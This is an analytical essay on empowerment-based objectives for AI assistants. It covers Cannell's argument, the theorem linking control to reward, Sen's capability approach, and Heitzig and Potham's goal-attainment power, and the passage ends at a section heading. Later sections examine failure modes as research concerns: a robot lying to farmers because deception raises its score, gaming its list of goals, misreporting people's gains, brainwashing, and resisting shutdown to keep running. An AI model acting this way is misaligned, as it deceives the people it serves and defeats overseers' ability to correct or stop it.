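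The first version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reported an average improvement of 192 per cent for a simulated programmer, compared with using an assistant trained on fixed-length completions. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits that figure but keeps the results from eighteen people.

### From autocomplete to day-long tasks

People's preferences about autocomplete are weak evidence about what they would want from a coding agent. Autocomplete lets the person intervene every few seconds, while a coding agent in 2026 may work for the equivalent of a day or more between instructions. The eighteen participants were writing the code themselves, on problems that fit on a page. An engineer who directs several agents might find it maddening if one stopped at every unpredictable token.

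Ellis and colleagues hope the same principle will extend to agents, which would carry out the steps a person would predictably have taken and leave the rest to the person. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should find the points in a task where a choice or commitment arises and offer those choices to the user. They see no principled method for doing this yet, which leaves users with either full autonomy or constant supervision. A user who can only accept or reject the finished program has at most one bit of control over a day's work. The program is also hard to check, because agents' changes to code tend to be longer than the reference solutions. Wang and colleagues propose measuring progress by having a user intervene at one of these points and comparing what the agent does next with what the user meant.

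The threshold rule is a candidate method, but it would need to judge each decision separately. The rule multiplies token probabilities, so even code in which every token is 99 per cent predictable falls below the 6 per cent threshold after about 275 tokens. An agent that wrote 50,000 such tokens would stop about 180 times, mostly for no good reason.

A more serious difficulty is that the rule depends on how well a model predicts the person. Ellis and colleagues did not show the problem statement to the model that judged predictability. An agent at work has the statement, the rest of the code and perhaps months of the programmer's earlier work, so it can predict far more of what they would write, and under the rule it would write all of that for them. If a model could predict a programmer perfectly, it would leave them nothing to write. Their effective empowerment would not fall, because perfectly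 predictable typing carries no information. But the model would have substituted for the programmer, since the program would no longer depend on their work.

If an assistant correctly predicts the program a programmer would have written, the programmer gets the same program in less time, and for many programs that may be all anybody wants. But people sometimes work out what they want by writing. Someone halfway through a design may notice that it is wrong, and an assistant that predicts the finished program at the start removes the half-hour of work in which they would have noticed.

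Even if the agent could perfectly estimate how much information each answer would provide, it could not rank its questions by importance. Asking whether to indent with tabs or spaces and asking whether to keep customers' medical records can each yield one bit. An agent that may interrupt only three times a day has to know which answers matter to the person, which requires some of the knowledge of their goals that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

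## Whether more control gives people what they want

An assistant could serve a person well without knowing their goals if almost every goal required the same means. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to sail round the world, for example, both need health, money, knowledge and people willing to help. The idea that different goals require the same means is known as instrumental convergence, and Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) bases an approach to safe AI on it.

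### Cannell's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most long-term goals call for the same means, and empowerment roughly measures how much of them a person has.
2. Approximations of empowerment are useful for building a highly capable AI, because such an AI also needs those means for whatever it is trying to do.
3. A highly capable AI will have a detailed model of the world that includes itself and other people.
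4. It can therefore estimate other people's empowerment much as it estimates its own. A selfish AI and a helpful one could be nearly the same machine, differing only in whose empowerment they maximise.
5. An AI that maximises people's empowerment serves their long-term goals without having to know what those goals are.

Cannell sees another advantage in leaving values out of the AI's objective. He thinks the values that differ most from empowerment are the most likely to change, so an AI that adopted today's version of them could make a mistake permanent.

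The fourth premise needs more support, because an AI that can estimate someone's power won't necessarily try to increase it. In the comments on Cannell's post, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, also doubts that an AI would have a clear enough concept of empowerment. He asks how someone should spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. Everyday examples of people helping people don't answer that, and they might not show how to empower people in a very strange future either. Cannell replies that he would build a measure of empowerment into the AI as its objective rather than rely on a concept it had learned. But someone would then have to write a formula that specifies which effects count and how far ahead to look.

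Cannell accepts several limits to his argument. In an exchange quoted in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022), he explains that he put "almost" in the title because the argument covers only the long term. The AI would have to learn people's short-term wants directly, which he expects to be much easier. He also counts sex and reproduction as the main human drives that empowerment doesn't explain, and he concedes that an AI serving a narrow group of people might try to end reproduction. People would also find it hard at first to tell a helpful AI from a selfish one, because both would begin by gathering power.

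Another limit is that empowerment is defined as a maximum over everything a person could physically do, even if they have no way of knowing how. For example, some fairly short string of characters, typed into the internet today, would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. You have no way of finding that string, but you could physically type it, so the formula counts the money as practically yours. Cannell thinks a usable measure should count only what a person could realistically work out how to do.

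### A theorem linking control to reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers what its authors believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward:

√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) × J

Here 𝓔 is the person's effective empowerment, in natural units of about 1.44 bits each. As before, β is how reliably the person picks the better action, and e is the constant 2.718. J is the total reward the person obtains, averaged over everything they might want, on a scale from 0 to 1. Turned round, the formula gives a minimum for the reward:

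J ≥ (e/β) × √𝓔

With β = 10, an effective empowerment of 1 unit would guarantee an average reward of at least 0.27, and 4 units would guarantee at least 0.54. Because these are only minimums, an assistant could raise effective empowerment from 1 unit to 4 while the person's actual reward fell from 0.9 to 0.6. The guarantee is weaker for people who choose more reliably, which corresponds to a higher β. At β = 100, 4 units guarantee only 0.05.

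The first step of the proof is that the direct effects of any one action fade over a long enough time. An observer can then use today's action to predict the distant future only through what it reveals about the person's wants, which will keep guiding what they do. The second step limits how much an action can reveal. A noisily rational person chooses almost at random when little depends on the choice, so the choice reveals almost nothing about what they want. If a person's actions reveal a lot, the person must have a good deal of reward to gain.

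The theorem assumes that the person is equally likely to want any possible state, so lying at the bottom of the stairs is as likely a goal as sitting at the top. The paper notes that any other distribution of wants would need a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want, which an assistant couldn't calculate without knowing something about people's goals.

The horizon must also be very long, though the paper doesn't specify how long, and lengthening it can make the guarantee almost worthless. Suppose a person can choose at each step which of two rooms to be in next, and the rewards of the two rooms always add up to 1. With β = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed reward is a little under 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 0.02, although the person gets about 0.5. The guarantee shrinks because each step is a smaller part of a longer future and so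 carries less information about it.

### Choices with no way back

The remaining assumption, as written, is only that the person can reach every state from the start by some course of action. The proof needs the much stronger assumption that what the person does now has no effect on the distant future.

The theorem can fail when choices are irreversible. Suppose a person stands in front of two gates, each leading to a different garden that they cannot leave once they enter. They can reach both gardens from the start, so the assumption holds as written. But their first step determines which garden they stay in forever, so their effective empowerment is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, if they are equally likely to choose either gate. With β = 1, the theorem would then guarantee an average reward of at least 2.26, even though the maximum is 1.

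Many of the decisions people care about most resemble those gates, and critics of empowerment have concentrated on them. One reader of Cannell's post pointed to the Lunar Lander copilot of Du and colleagues, which hovered instead of landing when its designers gave empowerment too much weight. Cannell answered that the game is too short to show what empowerment leads to. He argued that a real craft runs out of fuel, a crash kills the pilot, and a pilot who lands safely can live for years.

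A longer horizon helps. Suppose a craft in the air can reach 32 places within five steps, which is 5 bits of empowerment, and a landed craft stays where it is. An assistant that looks five steps ahead will keep the craft in the air. Now suppose the fuel lasts ten steps and a pilot who has landed can eventually walk to any of eight places. An assistant that looks twenty steps ahead will land, because landing leaves the pilot with 3 bits and running out of fuel leaves none. However, it has reason to wait until the fuel is nearly gone, because the pilot can choose where to land until then. It also has no particular reason to land between the flags, which is the goal of the game.

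*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* itself gives a more ordinary example. A couple who have a child can go to far fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that makes it harder for people to start families. If the couple could choose among 16 holidays before having the child and 4 afterwards, their empowerment has fallen by 2 bits.

A longer horizon might change this result too. Cannell observes that children usually share their parents' interests and can help them live longer. That is often true, but the assistant's support would then depend on whether the child ends up helping the parents, and many couples would want a child even if it permanently reduced their options. Counting the child's own future control would also favour having the child, but it would favour having children the couple don't want just as strongly.

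### Power that nobody spends

People also want some things for their own sake. In his comment on Cannell's post, Byrnes gives fun and freedom from suffering as examples. Someone may want a painkiller even if it makes them drowsy and limits what they can do that afternoon.

Cannell replies that evolution gave people drives that approximate empowerment, because reproduction comes decades after birth, too far ahead for a brain to plan towards directly. On this view, curiosity, social status and much of what people call fun serve to increase a person's power. Byrnes accepts part of this but denies that it shows what people want. Fear of heights keeps people from falling off cliffs, and a quick temper can give someone a reputation that deters enemies. But a hot-tempered person isn't calculating their future options, and may never understand why the temper helps. Similarly, evolution may have favoured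 friendship because friends are useful, but people can still want friends who are of no use to them.

A strong optimiser will find the cases where giving people more power does not give them what they want. Byrnes imagines a system of automatic contracts that lets people cooperate better than trust and friendship do. An AI that maximised people's power might install the system and remove those feelings. Cannell answers that the AI would need a conservative definition of what counts as human, or else it could satisfy its objective by turning people into something easier to empower. That seems right, but then the definition protects friendship, rather than the empowerment objective, and somebody still has to decide which feelings are part of being human.

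Byrnes also argues that an AI designed always to increase people's future power would never favour their using that power now. A person with £100 could buy a good dinner or invest the money. An assistant that scores each choice by the options it leaves the person next year would rate investing higher, and would do the same again next year. Worse, it would have an incentive to make the person stop wanting good dinners.

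Cannell suggests having the AI maximise people's empowerment at a fixed date. If that date is 2048, how people use their power in 2049 doesn't affect its objective. Byrnes agrees that this would solve the problem of endless saving. It would not help anybody who wanted a child, or an expensive dinner, in 2047. Cannell's more general version replaces the single date with a schedule that discounts the future as people do, and adds a learned model of their short-term wants. The AI then has to know how much a person values a dinner tonight compared with their savings, which is a large part of knowing what they value.

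In the comments on Cannell's post, Byrnes compares two more cases. In one, an AI gathers resources on Monday and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, and from Tuesday the person gathers more resources themselves. Either could increase the person's later empowerment, and Byrnes doesn't see how the formula would favour the first. Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people could produce wealth more effectively than a brainwashed person could. This makes brainwashing inefficient, which is a weak reason to expect an AI to avoid it. Cannell's preferred outcome also involves a great deal of substitution, because the AI does the work that gives the person power.

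### Fences, drugs and mistakes

Sometimes people seem better off with fewer options. Another reader of Cannell's post mentioned fences at the top of stairs and limits on the sale of dangerous drugs. Cannell replied that such restrictions can be empowering, because injury and addiction take away far more options than they do.

Whether he is right depends on which version of empowerment the assistant uses. The maximum version scores a person's options by the best use they could make of them. Removing an option can't raise that score, so fencing off an open staircase never counts as helping a toddler, because the score is calculated as if the toddler never falls.

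An assistant that predicts what the toddler will actually do can reach a different answer. Suppose an uninjured toddler can play in any of eight places tomorrow, which is 3 bits, and an injured one can't play anywhere. A fence removes one of the eight places and leaves 2.81 bits. Leaving the staircase open averages 2.85 bits if the chance of a fall is 5 per cent, so the fence isn't justified, but only 2.70 bits if the chance is 10 per cent, which is low enough to justify the fence.

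Cannell argued that the AI doesn't need a model of human irrationality here, because it could use its own better understanding of the world instead of the child's. But understanding stairs only lets the AI predict what would happen if the child fell. To estimate how likely a fall is, the AI also has to predict how often this child makes mistakes.

Adults who take drugs are a harder case, because the assistant also has to decide what counts as a mistake. One person takes an addictive drug because they underestimate the risk, while another understands the risk and thinks the experience is worth it. Both may lose the same options, so an assistant that measures only options will try to stop them both.

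Paternalism is interfering with people's choices for their own good. An assistant whose objective leaves out people's goals can still be paternalistic. It never claims to know what is good for anyone, but it favors keeping options open over using them, so it will work against people who disagree, such as a monk taking permanent vows.

The most serious case is a person who wants to die. Cannell accepts that an AI maximising only that person's empowerment would never want them to die, and he counts this in its favour. He imagines a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour, and who would earlier have wanted someone to prevent his death. The example is persuasive because the wish comes from an illness the man would want cured, but the argument is much weaker for someone with an incurable disease who asks for help to die, which several countries allow. Both deaths reduce empowerment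 to zero, so the measure scores them the same.

### Helping people who have made up their minds

One possible fix is for the assistant to keep a person's options open while they are undecided and help with their goal once they commit to one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a gradual version, in which the system favours a person's future options more strongly the less confident it is about their preferences. These options include being able to change their beliefs and values, so the system should also avoid steering an undecided person towards a fixed opinion.

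A simple form of this idea would give the assistant the score

p × value of the inferred goal + (1 − p) × value of the options left

where p is its confidence that it has the goal right. In Lunar Lander, suppose a landing is worth 1 if the pilot wants it, and staying in the air is worth 1 in options. The assistant will then land once it is more than 50 per cent sure that the pilot wants to. If the designer had made the options worth 4, it would have to be more than 80 per cent sure. The designer has to decide how many bits of choice a landing is worth, and neither information theory nor the pilot's behaviour supplies that number.

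This would still be a clear improvement on a copilot that hovers forever. The assistant could often just ask, since a pilot who wants to land or a couple who want a child can say so. But the switch brings back the difficulties of goal inference when errors do the most harm. An assistant that mistakes a passing mood for a commitment may help somebody make a choice they can't reverse.

Another fix is to weight options by how much people are likely to care about them. This resembles the correction the theorem needs when wants are unevenly spread. Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power, which *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops further, starts from possible goals rather than bits. A weighted measure could give no weight to ten thousand ways of arranging the gravel on a drive and great weight to being able to see one's children. It could also count the couple's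 decision to have a child as a gain, if being a parent had more weight than the lost holidays.

Byrnes would go further and make human flourishing the aim. An AI that wanted people to flourish would usually give them more power, because power helps people live well, but it would not object when they used it up. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case for this aim in *Positive Alignment*. They describe flourishing as a mixture of health, satisfaction with life, meaning, character and close relationships, and stress that the mixture varies between people and cultures.

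Laukkonen and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by separating guidance that a user has agreed to from values that a developer imposes. A user could ask for a system that supports their long-term growth, or choose one that strictly follows instructions. They compare this to hiring a lawyer or a doctor, whose judgement the client wants but whose advice the client can refuse.

Consent handles the drug example fairly well. Someone who fears addiction can ask the assistant in advance to refuse to help them get the drug, and someone who made no such request can expect it not to interfere. But people can change their minds. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food and later told it to forget that instruction. She consented both times, so consent alone can't settle which request the assistant should follow.

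### Options people have reason to value

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen spent decades on a similar problem in welfare economics. His capability approach judges how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be, rather than by their income or reported happiness. In Sen's example, a person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but the one who is fasting could choose to eat.

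Empowerment in its original form also distinguishes the fasting person from someone with no food, because it counts the meal the fasting person could eat. Effective empowerment doesn't distinguish them if the fasting person never eats on fast days. Their behaviour is then equally predictable, so both score zero for control over whether they eat. Effective empowerment is easier to train on, but on this point it is further from what Sen had in mind.

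Sen disagrees with both versions about which options matter. He defined capability as the freedom to live in ways that a person has reason to value, and he objected to measuring freedom by counting options. Three terrible options give a person less freedom than three good ones, although both sets measure 1.58 bits. He also distinguished what people have reason to value from what they happen to want. People who have lived with severe deprivation often learn to want very little, and Sen didn't think their modest wishes showed that they had enough. An assistant that inferred such a person's goals from their behaviour would help them get only the little they had learned to want.

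So the approach needs an account of which freedoms matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, friendship and other relationships, play, and control over one's environment. Sen declined to endorse a fixed list because he thought the right list depended on its purpose and that people should settle it through public discussion.

An AI system can't leave the matter that open, because choosing between two actions requires weights, at least implicitly, for every option it affects. A public debate about play and bodily health doesn't produce numbers. If nobody else supplies the weights, the developer's training choices will set them. Laukkonen and colleagues want communities to adapt systems to their own values and many separate bodies to oversee the result. That would spread the decision among more people, though a community's list may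 suit its leaders better than it suits a member who wants to leave.

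## Power measured by the goals a person can attain

Sen wanted public debate to settle which freedoms matter, but a robot has to act before the debate is over. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, propose a measure that can be used without settling that question. It combines how reliably a person could get each item on a long list of things they might conceivably want. A robot using this measure never guesses which item the person wants at the moment.

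Heitzig and Potham published a first version of this measure, goal-attainment power, in August 2025. A year later, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derived a revised version from axioms and named Sen's capability approach as its inspiration.

### From chances to bits

A goal here is a condition that the world could be in, such as the person being in the garden. The person's capability for a goal is 1 once the condition holds, and 0 if events have ended without it. At any earlier moment,

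capability now = γ × average capability at the next step

where γ discounts for delay. If γ is 0.99 and the person is certain to reach the garden in ten steps, their capability for that goal is 0.90. The average covers what the robot will do, what other people will probably do, and what this person would do if they wanted to be in the garden. For the people, the robot relies on a model of human behaviour that somebody has to supply.

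Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

power = log₂ ( C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + … )

C₁ is the capability for the first goal, C₂ for the second, and so on. The number ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and sets how much extra weight the measure gives to reliable goals over doubtful ones. The table uses ζ = 2 and leaves out delay.

| What the person can attain | Sum | Power in bits |
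|---|---|---|
| Four goals, each for certain | 4 | 2 |
| Two goals, each for certain | 2 | 1 |
| Four goals, each half the time | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 |
| The same one goal whatever they do | 1 | 0 |
| One of four goals, drawn by lot whatever they do | 4 × 1/16 = ¼ | −2 |

(The 2026 axioms also require that some goal on the list always holds already. This adds at least 1 to every sum, so power can't be negative. The examples here leave that goal out, as several of the paper's toy models do.)

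Heitzig and Potham find ζ = 2 natural partly because complete control over four outcomes then scores as far above zero as pure chance among them scores below it. Oddly, the measure can also give a person a higher score for predictable outcomes they don't control. A prisoner who gets the same dinner every night scores higher than one whose guards draw the dinner by lot, although neither has any say.

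### What the axioms settle

Capability must satisfy six axioms. For example, it may depend only on how likely each course of events is, and it must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. A family of formulas satisfies all six axioms, and narrowing it further would have required assumptions that Heitzig and Potham found hard to defend. They therefore chose the simplest formula, the discounted average, and call this a pragmatic choice.

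The axioms for individual power do more of the work:

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| The names of goals make no difference, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher | Give each goal a score and add the scores up |
| A goal the person can't reach adds nothing | The score for zero capability is zero |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | The score climbs ever more steeply |
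| Making every goal harder by the same factor never changes a ranking | The score is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power in two unrelated situations adds up | Take the logarithm |

Together these requirements fix everything except the value of ζ, so anyone who dislikes the formula has to reject one of them. The preference for reliability is the easiest to doubt. If someone can get a doctor half the time they need one, and likewise a lawyer, their power is log₂(¼ + ¼), or −1 bit. A robot that made the doctor certain and the lawyer impossible would raise it to 0. Many people would refuse that trade, and nearly everyone would care which of the two they lost, but the measure doesn't depend on which goal is which.

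### Shorter menus

An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer people as many distinct options as it could, but their goal-attainment power falls once they have too many options to choose well.

If each option on a menu achieves a different goal and the person choosing is noisily rational with β = 2, adding options makes them more likely to pick one they didn't want.

| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the one they want | Power in bits (ζ = 2) | Empowerment in bits |
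|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 | 5.64 |

The best number of options is

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

which is about 6 here. Any menu of more than 40 scores below a single option, so the robot would sooner decide for the person than offer them 50 things.

Heitzig and Potham attribute this result to people's limited rationality, but it depends just as much on the preference for reliability. With ζ = 1, adding options would never lower the score, however careless the person was.

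The result is also very sensitive to β. The best menu has 54 options at β = 4 and about 2 at β = 1. If the robot assumes β is 2 when it is really 1, it will offer six options and leave the person with −0.43 bits, less than a single option would have given them. The model gives the same result for a restaurant menu and a row of similar switches unless somebody assigns them different values of β. But Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, which gives the robot a reason to sort the menu or otherwise help the person choose well.

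### Asking twice

In another toy case, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and makes a mistake in 10 per cent of orders and confirmations. The robot decides in advance how many confirmations it will require. If the person fails to confirm, they start again.

With a discount factor of 0.99, acting on the first order gives a capability of 0.89 for each goal. One confirmation raises this to 0.96, because the robot now does the wrong thing only if the person makes two mistakes in a row. A second confirmation lowers it very slightly, since the extra delay costs more than the remaining errors. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. (The 2025 paper said it would ask twice; the 2026 proof gives one confirmation, and the formula agrees.)

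With the same discount factor, the number of confirmations the formula gives rises and then falls as a person makes more mistakes. It gives none for someone who errs 1 per cent of the time and two for someone who errs 30 per cent of the time. It gives none for someone who errs 49 per cent of the time, because their answers are so close to random that confirming them wastes time.

The robot has a second reason to ask, which the toy case leaves out by assuming that the robot places no value on the person's later power. If an action is irreversible, the person loses the choice once the robot has acted, so waiting keeps their power high for longer. The same incentive kept Du and colleagues' lunar lander in the air, but goal-attainment power limits it. Capability depends on what the robot will actually do, so a copilot that never landed would give the pilot no power over where to land. This limit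 works only if the list of goals consists mainly of places to land, because hovering can still score well if the list also includes every position in the air.

### Buttons with labels

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns against using formal measures of power as targets for an AI. Its example is a remote control to the universe, which hardly empowers you if nobody tells you what the buttons do.

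Suppose each of a remote control's 16 buttons achieves a different goal. Its owner has 4 bits of empowerment whether or not the buttons are labelled, but their goal-attainment power depends on the labels. Without them, the owner has to press at random and gets what they want one time in 16, so their power is −4 bits. Labels raise it to +4 bits. A robot that maximised goal-attainment power would have good reason to label the buttons.

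Labels are useless if the robot can ignore them, so the robot also has reason to make binding commitments. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves a version of this for one perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out. The robot's best commitment is to do exactly what it would have done anyway. Its behaviour stays the same, so the person can still attain everything they could before, and knowing the robot's plan may help them choose better. The proof assumes that the robot always takes the highest-scoring action, but the robot Heitzig and Potham recommend does not.

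The 2025 version used a cruder method to create the same incentive to make promises. The robot assumed that people expect the worst of every action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism. But the robot uses the same model to predict what people can achieve, so the assumption also distorts its estimates for people who trust it.

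A robot often can't explain its whole plan. If it has only a few buttons to label, Heitzig and Potham suggest that it sort the possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons and find the behaviour that best serves each group. Pressing a button then commits the robot to the behaviour for that group. People already use machines in a fairly similar way, since a single setting has to serve many slightly different purposes.

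### Compared with empowerment

For a single choice, goal-attainment power is always at least as high as channel capacity, the quantity that defines empowerment, if every outcome is a goal, the person chooses perfectly and ζ = 1. The faulty door that flips the outcome 10 per cent of the time gives 0.53 bits of empowerment and 0.85 bits of goal-attainment power, or 0.70 with ζ = 2. The inequality is no longer guaranteed when the model allows for human error, which lowers goal-attainment power but leaves channel capacity unchanged.

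The door that always does the opposite of what the person intends still gives them a full bit of empowerment. But if the behaviour model records that the person doesn't know about the reversal, their capability for both goals is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that rewiring an interface so that every goal produces the wrong result can leave information measures unchanged, even though people never get what they want.

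In another constructed case, maximising empowerment selects the wrong interface. A person has three steps and might hold any of four goals. One interface gives them a board of seven switches that affect nothing they want. They can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8³ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other interface lets them attain whichever of the four goals they hold, but allows only 13 different histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot maximising empowerment would therefore give them the switches. Goal-attainment power is 2 bits for the useful interface and lower for the switchboard, where the person's capability is zero for every goal.

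Such cases are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 situations each. Every outcome was a goal and nothing was rewired. The ranking of situations by empowerment and the ranking by goal-attainment power still had an average correlation of only 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. (Heitzig is one of the paper's authors, so it isn't an independent assessment of the measure, though the proofs stand regardless.)

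Goal-attainment power handles substitution no better than empowerment does. Both measures give 6 bits for carrying a person to any of 64 rooms on request and only 3 for clearing the hallway. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to behave as an assistant that follows instructions. They address dependence with a separate adjustment that makes the robot assume it might fail.

The measure can be positive even when a person has lost all control. Suppose the list of goals includes being warm, fed and indoors, and a robot keeps somebody in that state whatever they do. Their capability is 1 for all three goals, so their power is 1.58 bits, but their empowerment is zero. The 2025 paper favoured goals that don't overlap, which would prevent this, but the 2026 axioms don't require such goals.

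Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that would catch the problem by comparing how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with the share of all listed goals that come about anyway. If people succeed 90 per cent of the time and a quarter of the listed goals typically come about, the outcomes must carry at least 1.37 bits of information about what people were pursuing. For the person who is always warm, fed and indoors, both figures are 100 per cent, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. The check needs a record of what people were trying to do, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend it only for monitoring, because training a system on the measurement would corrupt it.

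### Compared with goal inference

Goal-attainment power uses much the same model of human behaviour as goal inference, but in the opposite direction. The robot supposes that a person has a particular goal and predicts how far they would get towards it, rather than inferring the goal from their behaviour.

Predicting in this direction avoids some bad failures, because a robot that values access to every square doesn't have to guess the person's goal. Du and colleagues' goal-inferring assistant guessed wrong and left a block on the person's true goal. But a poor model of the person still does harm. If someone looks only a few steps ahead, a robot that assumes they are noisily rational will count distant goals they would never notice as within their reach, and may spend its time clearing paths they won't take.

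Neutrality between goals also makes the robot less helpful when a goal is obvious. If someone stands at a locked door with their shopping, the robot has no reason to prefer opening that door to opening one that leads somewhere they have never gone. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes that the robot weight each goal by its current estimate of how likely the person is to hold it, and revise the weights as it watches. The robot would behave more like an assistant or more like a pure empowerer depending on how quickly it learns and forgets. This seems the most promising way to use the measure, though the weights would bring back some of the risk of guessing the person's goals wrong.

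### Why the robot doesn't simply maximise

The full objective adds up power over time and across people, with most weight on those who have least. Heitzig and Potham then have the robot maximise this total only softly:

P(action) ∝ 2^(β_r × score of the action)

The score is in bits, and β_r sets how strongly the robot favours higher-scoring actions. With β_r = 5, the value used in the simulation, the robot chooses the higher-scoring of two actions 97 per cent of the time if their scores differ by 1 bit, and 59 per cent of the time if they differ by a tenth of a bit.

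An abstract for a talk on Heitzig and Potham's work explains the reasoning. A robot that fully maximised the measure would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its world model and their definition of power. The model will contain errors, and the definition probably leaves out important aspects of power. The robot would choose the actions where these errors and omissions raise the score most, as happened with the heavily optimised stand-in in the earlier example of three outputs. Choosing somewhat at random also lets the robot learn more about the world.

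Soft maximisation protects against small errors much better than large ones. If the model overrates an action by 2 bits, a robot with β_r = 5 is 1,024 times as likely to choose it as an equally good action that the model rates correctly. Lowering β_r would help, but the robot would then choose mediocre actions more often, especially when there are many of them. If one action is 1 bit better than each of a thousand others, the robot chooses it only 3 per cent of the time even at β_r = 5.

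It is also hard to make a language model hold back just by telling it to. Heitzig describes a bot built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and instructed to increase human empowerment but "not to maximize" it. The bot reasons well about its purpose, but often tells people that it is trying to maximise their empowerment. Heitzig takes this lapse as a reason for caution, though what a bot tells people doesn't prove how it chooses its actions.

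Heitzig would prefer a system whose decision rule programmers write by hand. Learned components would interpret what the system perceives, predict consequences and score actions for qualities such as honesty and legality. The fixed rule would first discard any action with more than a small chance of reducing people's combined power, then choose among the rest using the other scores, without strictly maximizing them. Using power as a limit instead of the system's whole aim reduces the pressure to exploit errors in the measure. The learned components could still be wrong, and Heitzig concedes that systems built this way are not yet as useful as learned ones.

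### Who writes the list

Because the calculation leaves out a person's actual goals, its result depends heavily on which possible goals are listed. Goal-attainment power, as derived, counts every goal equally, however trivial. If a person can arrange the gravel on their drive in ten thousand ways and can also see their children, losing access to the children would reduce their measured power by about 0.00014 bits. A robot could make up the loss by enabling one more gravel pattern.

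The level of detail matters in the same way. Suppose a person can go to the kitchen or the garden, so they have 1 bit of power, and locking the kitchen would remove all of it. If the robot's model divides the garden into nine squares and makes each square a goal, the person has 3.32 bits, and locking the kitchen removes only 0.15 bits. The robot then has much less reason to keep the kitchen open, even though nothing in the house has changed.

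Heitzig and Potham hope to address this problem by drawing the list of goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that the robot would need no data about any particular person. This would probably exclude most trivial goals, but it would also favour goals that people write about a lot, and someone would still have to decide how finely to divide them.

Their 2026 appendix considers removing the choice of goals by counting every state of the world as a goal. That makes power easier to compute, but it also makes the result depend entirely on how detailed the world model is. The 2025 paper had rejected single-state goals as implausibly specific and warned that the measure would behave badly when somebody refined the model, an objection that still seems right.

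A capable robot might also influence the list of goals. If the goals come from a model that the robot helps to train, it would benefit from learning fine distinctions where people are already powerful and coarse ones elsewhere. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising the measure can game the choice of goals, and have announced a separate manuscript on the problem and a possible fix.

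### Useful falsehoods

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might deceive people about one another. Suppose ten farmers share a well that will run dry if they all take as much as they like. Each farmer holds back only if they believe the others have taken so much that the well is about to fail. If the robot falsely tells each farmer that this has happened, they all hold back and the well lasts. Every farmer can then attain more goals than if the robot had told the truth, so lying scores higher on the measure.

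The proposed remedy is to penalise any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's model predicts. This would cover the lie about the other farmers but not a lie about the depth of the well, and someone would have to decide how large the penalty for a false belief should be, in bits of power.

Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such deception is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's combined power. They trust the measure too much. The farmers would reasonably say that someone else had been managing their decisions, and a measure of their power that rises when this happens omits something they care about.

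### One small test

Apart from the toy cases, the evidence that a robot can learn this objective comes from one small gridworld in the 2025 paper. A locked door separated a simulated person from a green square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know about the green square and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

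This is a good result for a robot that never received a reward for any of those steps, but the world was small enough to store every value in a table. In the first phase of training, the robot learned how the person would pursue each goal. In the second, it learned the person's capabilities together with its own behaviour. Heitzig and Potham expected the first phase to work reliably in larger worlds but were less sure about the second, because the person's capabilities and the robot's behaviour depend on each other.

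They have announced a companion paper on estimating the measure in larger worlds, and they call for tests with real people and thorough, independent attempts to break the approach. They want these attempts to look for failures such as "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of how people behave. A robot with such a model could report that everyone around it was gaining power when they were not.

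## Whether an empowering AI can still be corrected or stopped

Somebody who noticed such an error would want to correct the robot or switch it off. Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let people do that, and a robot that maximises human power has a reason to resist. For example, if the robot can carry a person to any of 64 rooms and they could walk to only eight, switching it off reduces their power by 3 bits. People lose more when a robot that gives them more power stops, so the objective gives that robot a stronger reason to keep running and to collect the electricity, spare parts and money that this takes.

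### Why most goals favour staying on

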